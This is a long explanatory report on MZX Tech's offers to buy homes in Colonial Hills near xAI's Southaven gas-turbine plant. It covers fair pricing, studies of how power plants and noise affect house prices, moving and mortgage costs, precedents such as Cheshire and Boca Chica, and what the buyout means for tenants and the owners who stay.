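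The lower asking price could mean that the noise is putting buyers off, but one house is weak evidence. The seller may have wanted a quick sale, or the wider market may have changed. A larger, updated house on Brookhaven Drive had an asking price of $205,000 when it sold in August 2025, the month the turbines started. MZX Tech has since bought a house on the same street, according to Royer.

Actual sale prices are better evidence than asking prices or a computer's estimate. Mississippi keeps them out of the public record, but real estate agents share many of them in a private database that a local appraiser can usually consult. An owner who pays for an independent appraisal can therefore reduce the company's advantage.

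The choice of comparable sales can greatly change what counts as a fair price. LendingOne's *Southaven, MS Investor Insights* (2026) reports that investors paid an average of $135,000 in the ZIP code that includes Colonial Hills. Across Southaven, they paid an average of $164,000 for houses worth $254,000. LendingOne lends to investors, so it has a reason to make such deals look profitable, but a large discount is plausible because investors often buy houses in poor condition or from people who need cash quickly. Their purchases are a bad comparison for a well-kept family home, though a buyer could use them to defend a low offer.

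Tax valuations can also make an offer look more generous than it is. Zillow lists a tax value of $61,110 for the Dottley Drive house, so an offer of three times that would still be slightly below Zillow's estimate. In 2019 SpaceX offered homeowners in Boca Chica Village, Texas, three times the appraised value (Associated Press, 2019), but the appraisals were so low that the offers were close to market value, according to Texas Standard.

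### Market value may already include the damage

Suppose a house would be worth $180,000 if xAI had never come to Southaven, and the plant has reduced its value by 7%, to $167,400. If MZX Tech pays that amount, the owner loses $12,600 and receives nothing for past disturbance or for the release. The company pays less because its own turbines lowered the home's value.

The Guardian's average of $180,000 may also be too low if it reflects prices in October 2026, after more than a year of noise. If the plant has lowered prices by 7%, a $180,000 house would have been worth about $193,500 without it.

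When a government agency buys land for a public project, the federal Uniform Relocation Act requires the valuation to ignore any rise or fall in price that the project caused. An agency planning a highway therefore can't buy houses at a discount because the plan lowered their prices. The Act does not cover a private buyer such as MZX Tech, which cannot force anyone to sell.

The federal rule doesn't apply to this offer, but the reason for it still holds if MZX Tech's turbines reduce what other buyers would pay for the homes. The company could argue that owners who are free to refuse don't need the rule's protection. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary buyer, whose own operations don't lower the price.

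An owner who has already decided to move could save the agent's commission by accepting the offer. An ordinary seller might pay an agent 5% of the price, or about $8,400 on a $167,400 house. The owner keeps that money if MZX Tech pays its own agents and the owner doesn't hire one. An offer at today's market value could then be better than any other available, even though it doesn't compensate the owner for the plant.

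The timing also favours the company. MZX Tech began buying while dozens of temporary turbines were still at the plant. If the neighbourhood becomes quieter and prices recover once the turbines are gone, the company will gain on every house it has bought. Owners who expect a recovery could wait, or ask for a share of the profit if MZX Tech later resells the house. Those who expect the 41 permanent turbines and the new data centers to keep prices down have more reason to sell now.

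### How much power plants and noise reduce house prices

The 7% in the example is the top of the range found by the most relevant study. *The Effect of Power Plants on Local Housing Values and Rents* (Davis, 2011) used confidential census records to examine American neighbourhoods where power plants opened during the 1990s. House values and rents within two miles of a new plant fell by 3% to 7% compared with places that had similar housing and residents. Davis's 2008 working paper compared neighbourhoods near the plants with others farther away and found a fall of 3% to 5%.

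Davis also found some evidence of larger losses within a mile of a plant and around plants with a large capacity. Both conditions apply to the nearest streets in Colonial Hills, so 7% could underestimate the loss there.

Other factors suggest a smaller loss. The land was already a power station site, so nearby house prices may have been somewhat lower even before xAI arrived. xAI's investment could also raise demand for housing as workers move to the city, and MZX Tech's purchases add to that demand. The census figures also have a weakness, because owners estimate the value of their own homes. But the fall in rents makes the result more convincing, since tenants know what they pay.

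Estimates of how other kinds of industrial plant affect house prices vary widely. *Do Housing Prices Reflect Environmental Health Risks?* (Currie, Davis and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,600 openings and closings of plants that emit toxic pollutants. House values within a mile fell by 1.5% when a plant opened and rose by 1.5% when one closed, with most of the effect within half a mile. In the revised analysis, published in 2015, the fall within half a mile was 11%. An average for a whole neighbourhood can therefore hide a serious loss on the closest streets.

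Research on airports gives a separate estimate for noise. In 2004 the economist Jon Nelson combined 20 studies of airport noise and house prices and found that American homes lost about 0.5% to 0.6% of their value for each extra decibel. At that rate, a house would lose 5% to 6% of its value if the Southaven plant raised the average noise there by 10 decibels. Turbines don't sound like aircraft, but this estimate is close to the loss Davis found near power plants.

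Rivera and Loveridge (2022), in *Coal-to-gas fuel switching and its effects on housing prices*, found that property values within a mile of power stations rose by roughly 12% to 20% after the stations switched from coal to gas. The increase was greater for homes where the wind carried more of the emissions. Coal is much dirtier than gas, so these percentages can't be applied to Southaven. But the study supports the idea that prices recover when a source of pollution goes away.

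For a $180,000 house, these percentages come to:

| Change near the house | Effect on price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New power plant within 2 miles | 3% to 7% lower | $5,400 to $12,600 |
| New toxic plant within 1 mile, 2013 estimate | 1.5% lower | $2,700 |
| New toxic plant within half a mile, 2015 estimate | 11% lower | $19,800 |
| 10 more decibels of aircraft noise | 5% to 6% lower | $9,000 to $10,800 |
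| Coal units closed within 1 mile | 12% to 20% higher | $21,600 to $36,000 |

Home prices near ordinary data centers would be a poor substitute for this evidence, because most data centers get their power mainly from the grid and don't have dozens of gas turbines running beside them.

A fall in price also doesn't fully measure what residents lose. People who buy near a noisy plant tend to be less bothered by the noise or more in need of a cheap house. The discount they accept may be much smaller than the amount needed to compensate a light sleeper who already lives there. Davis found signs of this sorting, with average household income falling in neighbourhoods near new plants.

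Buyers may also be unaware of some of the harm, because they can hear a turbine during a viewing but can't tell what is in the air. Currie and colleagues found effects on infant health up to a mile from toxic plants, although most of the fall in house prices was within half a mile.

### The cost of buying another house

ATTOM's *Southaven, MS Real Estate & Property Data* gave a median home price of $296,008 in September 2025, 64% more than the Guardian's average for the area near the plant. That gap may overstate how hard it would be to move, because the average single-family house in the city has 2,061 square feet and is 28 years old. Dividing the median price by that average size gives about $144 per square foot, close to the $148 that the owner of the Dottley Drive house was asking. A small, older house elsewhere in Southaven might cost about the same as one in Colonial Hills.

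If 418 households sold to MZX Tech and tried to stay in Southaven, they would have difficulty finding enough homes to buy. ATTOM counted 788 home sales in the whole city over a year, in every price range, so these households would need more than half as many homes as are normally sold there in a year. They would be looking mostly at the cheapest ones, often in competition with investors. The first families to sell would have the best choice, and those who sold later could face higher prices.

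For many owners, the mortgage matters more than moving costs. Taylor Logsdon bought a house for $79,000 about 11 years ago, according to Scientific American. A family that borrowed that full amount for 30 years at 4% would pay about $377 a month before tax and insurance, and would still owe about $60,000 after 11 years.

If MZX Tech pays $180,000, the family has $120,000 after paying off the loan. Its new monthly payment depends on the next house and the interest rate, here 6.5% for 30 years:

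| Sale price | Price of next house | New loan | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 | $379 |
| $167,400 | $180,000 | $72,600 | $459 |
| $180,000 | $296,000 | $176,000 | $1,112 |

In the best case the monthly payment hardly changes, but the family pays for 11 more years, which adds about $50,000. If MZX Tech deducts the plant's effect from the price, the family pays another $80 a month. A house at the city's median price would almost triple the original payment. Logsdon could therefore be right to doubt that her family can afford to move, even if her house is now worth more than twice what she paid.

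The family also has to pay for the move itself. With $3,000 for movers and 3% of the price in closing costs on the next house, a fuller calculation looks like this:

| What the owner needs | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the house without the plant | $180,000 |
| Movers | $3,000 |
| Closing costs on a $180,000 replacement | $5,400 |
| Past disturbance, at the $4,200 in the earlier rental example | $4,200 |
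| Total | $192,600 |

An offer at today's market value of $167,400 would be $25,200 too low, so MZX Tech would have to pay $192,600, or about 15% more. That total includes nothing for the more expensive mortgage, the risk of a later illness or the family's attachment to the house. It would be lower if the plant had reduced the house's price by less than 7%, and some owners would happily accept less to get away from the noise.

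Public agencies have to pay some of these costs when they displace people. For projects under the Uniform Relocation Act, they cover reasonable moving expenses and can pay eligible homeowners up to $41,200 towards the higher price, mortgage interest and closing costs of a comparable home.

The city of Southaven traded its police and fire training site for other land and the money to build new facilities. A homeowner who asked MZX Tech for the cost of a replacement house would be asking for a similar deal on a much smaller scale.

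### What a better price would cost xAI

At the Guardian's average price, all 418 homes would cost roughly $75 million, less than 0.4% of the $20 billion investment that Governor Reeves's office announced for Southaven.

If the plant has reduced prices by 7%, paying every owner what their home would be worth without the plant would cost about $5.3 million more than paying today's market value. xAI spent more than that on its first sound wall. Adding the other items in the worked example would bring the extra cost to about $10.5 million, still less than the $12.8 million xAI promised for the berm and trees.

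Buying the homes would cost so little compared with the project that affordability is a poor reason for a low offer. But a company's ability to pay doesn't make a house worth more, and MZX Tech has ordinary commercial reasons to bargain. If the first sellers get a high price and tell their neighbours, later owners will expect at least as much. The last owner on a street may ask for far more if the company needs that lot.

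### How other companies have paid

Nscale, a company building a data center in Mason County, West Virginia, has published more about how it sets its prices than xAI has. In June 2026 it was offering to buy 53 houses in Meadowlands Estates, a subdivision beside the site. Ross (2026), in *Mason County data center developer offers to buy neighbors' homes*, reported that Nscale would obtain three independent valuations of each house, take the highest and add a "material premium". It would also pay the closing costs.

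Construction had begun only that April, but neighbours were already complaining about dust, and muddy water from the site had entered at least five homes. Ten of the 53 owners (19%) had signed, and the local realtor said she hadn't needed to knock on doors. In Southaven the figure was 4%, if the realtor on the recording was right about both the 18 agreements and the target of 418. Nscale's terms may partly explain the higher rate, but people with mud in their homes may also have been particularly keen to leave.

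Ross's account comes from the site manager and the realtor, both of whom work on the purchases, and neither said how large the premium was. Ross mentions no release, but a short news story could easily omit one. Even so, owners in Meadowlands Estates know how the company will calculate their offers and can challenge a valuation that looks wrong, while owners in Colonial Hills have no published formula to check.

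The best-known American precedent is the buyout of Cheshire, Ohio, a village beside the coal-fired Gavin power plant. In 2001, new pollution-control equipment at the plant unintentionally caused blue clouds containing sulfuric acid to drift into the village. The plant's owner, American Electric Power, agreed in 2002 to buy most of Cheshire for about $20 million. The village had 221 residents and around 90 homes.

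If all the money had gone to homeowners, they would have received roughly $220,000 per home. News reports at the time described payments of around three times the homes' value. In return, residents gave up claims for health problems as well as property damage, and most had to leave, though some older residents got the right to stay for the rest of their lives.

| | Southaven | Mason County | Cheshire |
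|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | MZX Tech | Nscale | American Electric Power |
| Homes | 418, an unconfirmed target | 53 | About 90 |
| Who can sell | Owners the company approaches near the plant | Owners in one subdivision | Owners in most of the village |
| Price | No published formula | Highest of three valuations plus a premium | Reportedly about three times the value |
| Claims given up | Noise claims, exact wording unpublished | None reported | Property damage and health |

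The Cheshire payments are an imperfect benchmark for Southaven because American Electric Power was buying nearly a whole community and a release that expressly covered illness, so it had reason to pay far more than the houses were worth. Paying three times $180,000 for each of MZX Tech's 418 homes would cost about $226 million, or 1.1% of the announced investment. A seller in Colonial Hills would have a weak case for that price if the contract released only past noise claims, but a much stronger one if it also released claims over future illness.

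The residents of Cheshire also had lawyers who negotiated for them as a group, while MZX Tech's agents have been going door to door. Colonial Hills owners could still share a lawyer or appraiser, and they could compare their offers unless they have agreed to keep them confidential. They could ask for Nscale's terms, but the highest of three valuations would help them only if the appraisers valued each house as though the plant were not there.

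## What the homes are for, and what happens to tenants and remaining neighbours

MZX Tech has not announced what it will do with the homes it buys in Colonial Hills. Mayor Darren Musselwhite says they will house employees, which is plausible for some of the homes. It is less plausible for 418 homes, if the realtor's target is real, because xAI's new Southaven data center was to start with 145 staff.

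Tenants may have to move whatever xAI plans to do with the homes. The plans matter more to owners who stay, because they could end up living next to someone who works for Musk, an empty house or a building site.

### Possible reasons for the purchases

| Reason for buying | Homes the company would want | What it would do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Employee housing | Houses in good repair, on any street | Let them to staff |
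| A buffer around the plant | Every house closest to the turbines | Leave them empty or demolish them |
| Land for expansion | Whole blocks of adjoining lots | Apply for rezoning, then demolish |
| Fewer potential plaintiffs | Homes whose residents have the strongest noise claims | Anything, including resale |
| A company town | Most of the neighbourhood | Keep them for years and let them mainly to employees |

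These reasons can overlap. A company could buy a house to get a release, put an engineer in it for three years and then clear the lot.

The housing explanation has the most support, since both the realtor and the mayor have given it. Musselwhite linked it to the staff xAI will need as it expands, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot reported that Musk sleeps in a trailer near Memphis up to four nights a week while he oversees construction, so the company may well be short of housing. But even if all 145 of the first data center employees took a house each, 273 of the 418 would be left over. Construction crews could fill some of those, as could workers in the hundreds of permanent jobs that the Office of Governor Reeves has promised.

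A need for staff housing also doesn't explain why the company wants these particular houses. It could buy elsewhere in Southaven, where plant noise would disturb its staff less and the sellers would have no noise claims to release.

The release is poor evidence of a plan to reduce the number of plaintiffs, because any buyer in MZX Tech's position would want one. If the company only wanted to settle claims, it could pay owners a fraction of the price of a house for a release and let them stay. But that would cover only past noise, so to protect itself against later claims, the company would also have to buy a *noise easement*, a permanent right to make noise that affects the property. Buying the house gives the company similar protection and an asset it can use or resell.

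### What the company has done so far

The first three deeds were for houses on three different streets, which is weak evidence that the homes are meant for employee housing rather than a buffer or a cleared block. A company that buys only from willing sellers will start with scattered houses whatever it plans to do with them, and seven purchases are too few to show a pattern.

At the end of September, after the letter had become public, homeowners beside the plant told The Daily Memphian that they had received no offer. Colonial Hills, where the offers went, is about half a mile away. A company creating a buffer would normally start with the nearest houses, such as Krystal Polk's across the road, so the buffer explanation looks weaker unless MZX Tech approached those owners later.

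What happens to the houses will be the most useful evidence of the company's plans, but no news report has described MZX Tech demolishing one, renting one to an employee or asking the city to rezone the land. One tenant has received notice to leave, which makes it less likely that the company only wants to collect rent from current tenants. But it would need the house empty whether it planned to demolish it or move an employee in, and the landlord may have chosen to sell it empty without the company asking.

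Southaven's industrial zones allow storage warehouses, including "data storage", and Strebig reported that this wording covers data centers. The city would have to rezone a residential street to allow one there, which would be hard to miss because it requires public notice and a hearing. Mississippi courts also require evidence of either a mistake in the original zoning or a change in the character of the neighbourhood, together with a public need for the new zone.

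The buyout could make that test easier to pass, because a street where most houses stand empty and belong to a power company has changed in character. Nearby owners can also force a supermajority vote on a rezoning if enough of them protest, and each sale to MZX Tech removes a possible objector.

### The other land deals

xAI has bought a good deal of land around the plant that has no houses on it. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI buys 10 acres in Southaven*, reported a purchase in July and described a campus stretching across the state line. MZX Tech bought several more acres in October along with the first homes. In November another xAI subsidiary, CTC Property, bought 96.3 vacant acres in Whitehaven, the part of Memphis just north of the line, according to the Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI buys Whitehaven land*. The three parcels had once been part of a plan for a film studio.

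The most revealing deal is the land swap with the city. MZX Tech gave 69 acres and $40 million for the 51-acre police and fire training site on Tulane Road, opposite the plant. On 1 September the aldermen approved the design of a data center there. It would be xAI's second in Southaven and fifth in the area, counting those planned or under construction.

The swap shows how much the company will pay to be next to its power supply. The cash alone comes to about $784,000 for each acre it received. Assuming Colonial Hills lots average a quarter of an acre, 418 of them would cover about 105 acres and cost roughly $720,000 an acre at the Guardian's average house price. The houses would therefore be slightly cheaper per acre than the police training ground.

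The company would still have good reasons to look elsewhere for land. The three parcels in the Whitehaven purchase cover nearly as much land as 418 house lots, and nobody lived on them. In Colonial Hills it would need hundreds of separate sales, and a single owner who refused could spoil the site.

The company may want more land, however. Musk told investors in August that he wanted its data centers to draw 20 gigawatts of power by 2027, with 15 gigawatts coming from a "power plant", Strebig reported. The permanent Southaven plant will produce 1.2 gigawatts. Musk's forecasts are often too optimistic, and he did not tie the whole figure to Southaven, but supplying even a small part of the difference would take many more turbines.

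The land deals make it less likely that xAI needs the homes for its next data center, since it has been able to get large sites without them. It could still expand later onto any property it owns by then.

### Boca Chica, Texas

SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, has bought out neighbours before. Boca Chica Village was a hamlet of about 35 houses near a beach in the far south of Texas, outside any city limits. Some of the homeowners were retired northerners who spent winters there. SpaceX built a rocket site around the village, and by 2019 residents had experienced an accidental brush fire and received notices warning of possible explosions.

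In a letter dated 12 September 2019, SpaceX offered to buy the homes of people living near its Texas launchpad. It admitted it "did not anticipate that local residents would experience significant disruption", and said larger operations and safety rules would make the disruption harder to limit. It offered three times the appraised value and would pay the closing costs, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Tries Buying Out Homeowners Around Starhopper's Texas Launchpad*. Sellers would also get invitations to private launch viewings. Owners had two weeks to decide, and SpaceX said the terms were not negotiable.

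Several homeowners refused. Terry and Bonnie Heaton, who had lived there for 18 years, told MyRGV, a local news site, that SpaceX's appraisal was several thousand dollars below one their bank had obtained five years earlier. Terry said he would take $1 million, but Bonnie wasn't sure she would leave even for that.

Their neighbour Celia Johnson described a problem with the appraisals. Appraisers look at recent sales of similar houses, and in a hamlet of 35 houses many of them were to SpaceX, at prices she said were well below market value. She said one neighbour had paid well over $100,000 for a house and sold it to the company for $50,000. If sales like that cut the appraisal of a $100,000 house to $50,000, an offer of three times the appraisal would be one and a half times the house's value.

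The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in Colonial Hills if early sellers accept low prices from MZX Tech, because an appraiser who uses those sales will value the next house lower. Owners there are better placed than Johnson was, because Southaven has hundreds of other sales a year to compare. They could ask an appraiser to leave out sales to the company.

SpaceX used some of the homes it bought for its workers. In May 2025 about 200 of the 283 eligible voters nearby, most of them SpaceX employees, approved turning the area into a city called Starbase. The new mayor had worked for SpaceX for 12 years (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX company town is reportedly notifying residents*). Within weeks the city was considering a new zoning plan. It sent some property owners notice of a hearing to determine whether they "may lose the right to continue using" their property for its current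 use.

Terry Heaton worried in 2019 that the company would eventually force him and his wife out. However tough they talked, he said, "the reality is the time will come".

Boca Chica is therefore good evidence that a Musk company may use bought homes for staff and stay for the long term. Both cases began with an industrial operation that made life harder for its neighbours, followed by the company's offer to buy them out. But SpaceX gave a formula and a deadline in Texas, and MZX Tech's letter contained neither. SpaceX also had a stronger safety reason for its offer, since people cannot stay in their houses during some rocket tests.

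### Whether Colonial Hills could become a company town

Musselwhite has said the buyouts won't turn Colonial Hills into a company town, TechSpot reported. If he means a second Starbase, he is almost certainly right. Voters at Starbase, in Texas, could create a city because no city governed the area, but Colonial Hills is already part of Southaven. The roughly 1,130 residents of 418 homes would make up only 2% of Southaven's population of about 55,000. Even if they all worked for xAI and voted the same way, they could not choose the mayor, though they might matter in a close race for alderman.

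A neighbourhood where one employer owns the houses can also be called a company town. The mayor's denial is less reassuring in this sense, because he has said that the company will buy homes for its staff. People who rent from their employer can lose their home along with their job. They would also have a reason not to complain about the turbines, and the remaining owners would have fewer allies at public meetings.

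Musk's companies have planned this kind of settlement elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reported on a proposed town for employees outside Austin, Texas, on part of the 3,500 to 6,000 acres that Musk had reportedly bought. The site already had some modular homes and signs reading "welcome, snailbrook". This makes the residents' fear reasonable, but Snailbrook was planned for open land, and MZX Tech had bought only seven homes in the Southaven area by the start of November. The residents will have much more reason for fear if the company buys whole streets and lets the homes only to its own people.

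### Tenants

A tenant has no say in whether the landlord sells. One Southaven renter received 60 days' notice after the landlord accepted a buyout offer, according to a Mississippi Today report summarised by EconoTimes. The renter said neither the landlord nor the company had offered to pay for the move. EconoTimes published its summary on 30 October, so the notice would have expired by 29 December at the latest.

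That notice is probably lawful. Mississippi requires 30 days' written notice to end a month-to-month tenancy, so the renter may have received twice the minimum. But a sale doesn't normally end a fixed-term lease. Unless the lease allows early termination, the buyer has to wait for it to expire or pay the tenant to leave.

State law gives tenants little else. Landlords don't have to pay moving costs, and they have up to 45 days after a tenancy ends to return a deposit, so a family may have to pay a new deposit before getting the old one back. Repairs can also become a problem when the owner is about to sell. According to a renters' guide from the Mississippi State Department of Health, state law doesn't expressly allow tenants to withhold rent until the landlord makes a repair. Tenants can sometimes do the work and deduct the cost from their rent, but only after giving written notice.

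Mississippi is one of the most eviction-friendly states in the country, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *What are the causes and consequences of Mississippi’s rampant evictions?* (2022), and its eviction records are inconsistent from county to county. Better records would still miss most people affected by the buyout, because a tenant who leaves when the notice expires never appears in an eviction case, and a deed doesn't show whether the seller lived in the house. The number of renters who have to move could therefore stay unknown even after MZX Tech finishes buying the homes.

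Tenants get much more help when federal money pays for a buyout. Airports often use federal grants to buy homes in areas with heavy aircraft noise, and the Uniform Relocation Act applies to those purchases. An owner who sells voluntarily may not qualify for relocation payments, but a tenant who has to leave because of the sale generally does, since the tenant did not agree to the sale.

| | Tenant in the Southaven buyout | Tenant in a federally funded buyout |
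|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days in the reported case | At least 90 days |
| Moving costs | None offered, by the renter's account | Reasonable costs or a fixed payment |
| Higher rent elsewhere | No help required | Usually up to $9,570 |

The rent payment normally covers 42 months of the difference between the old rent and the rent for a comparable home. If a family paying $1,200 a month has to pay $1,400 for a comparable home, it would receive 42 × $200, or $8,400. Low-income tenants can qualify for more than the difference in rent, because the payment also depends on what they can afford.

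The Act doesn't bind MZX Tech, but matching the Act's payments would be cheap. If a quarter of the 418 homes had tenants, and each household received the full $9,570 plus $2,000 for movers, the total would be about $1.2 million, less than a tenth of what xAI promised to spend on the earth berm and its trees.

The buyout could also affect renters whose homes aren't bought. In Brownsville, the city nearest to Boca Chica, rents rose as SpaceX expanded. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Christopher Basaldú had to find new housing, and some people there blamed Musk's posts encouraging workers to move to the area. Southaven is part of a much larger housing market, so a few hundred newcomers should have less effect. The pressure would be greatest on cheap rental houses near the plant, where the buyout removes homes just as displaced tenants start looking for them.

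Tenants who move keep their claims for past noise, so they could still benefit from the noise lawsuit. An offer of moving money might require them to sign a release giving up those claims, so it's worth checking the terms before accepting.

### Owners who stay

Nobody has promised that the offer will stay open, and the bargaining position of owners who refuse to sell depends partly on why the company is buying. If MZX Tech wants a buffer or a building site, the last house on a street is worth far more to it than the first, and its owner can bargain hard. If it wants employee housing or releases, the houses are largely interchangeable, and an owner who waits may find that the company has bought enough and stopped.

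Owners who wait are therefore taking a risk. MZX Tech's purchases are probably supporting local prices, but that support would end if the company stopped buying, and prices could fall further if it later sold dozens of houses at once. Owners would gain, though, if the permanent turbines turned out to be quiet and other buyers returned.

Empty houses are the most immediate risk to a street. In a 2013 study of the Cleveland area, Stephan Whitaker and Thomas Fitzpatrick found that each additional vacant or tax-delinquent property within 500 feet lowered a home's sale price by 1% to 2.7%. Many of those houses were neglected. xAI can afford upkeep, so its homes should do less damage if it maintains them, and less still if employees live in them. A long row of empty houses would still make the street lonelier, particularly for older residents who rely on their neighbours.

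Airports also buy homes because of noise, and those that use federal noise grants generally have to put the land to a use compatible with the noise once they no longer need to hold it. Some remove the houses, while others insulate them and resell them with a noise easement. The plan Musselwhite describes would put new residents into houses that the company bought partly because previous residents complained about noise. Insulating the houses first would be sensible, and the company could offer the same work to owners who stay.

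Those owners are unlikely to be forced out of their homes. Mississippi voters amended the state constitution in 2011 to stop governments from taking land by eminent domain and handing it to a private business within ten years. The amendment has an exception for some electricity facilities, but nobody has proposed using it in Southaven. Rezoning would not usually make an owner leave either, because cities generally let existing houses remain when zoning rules change.

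Even if the company buys every house on the realtor's list, the noise will still reach people who live farther away. Elizabeth Rose, a piano teacher who lives about two miles from the plant, told the Guardian that it had woken her at 2 a.m. and 3 a.m. The noise makes her "so angry" that she sometimes has to leave, according to TechSpot. Scientific American reported that at least 27 of the 41 permanent turbines were already under construction in July. The Tulane Road data center will add cooling equipment and construction traffic opposite the plant.

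People who stay are therefore relying on xAI's promise of a quieter plant, and its dealings with Memphis show how weak such promises can be. The company said it would build a water recycling plant there, but local officials never got a binding agreement, and the city attorney acknowledged that Memphis was depending on "goodwill and corporate partnership". xAI stopped work with the project partly finished, and an advocate for the city's aquifer estimated that completing it would cost another $100 million. The company's president has since said construction could restart in early 2027.

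A Memphis ordinance directs 25% of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, to projects in zip codes within five miles of two of the company's sites. Southaven could likewise set aside part of its xAI revenue for soundproofing or help with moving. The city could also ask xAI for a written noise limit at the nearest homes and a guaranteed purchase price for owners who decide to leave later. The price guarantee would let owners hear the permanent turbines before deciding whether to sell.
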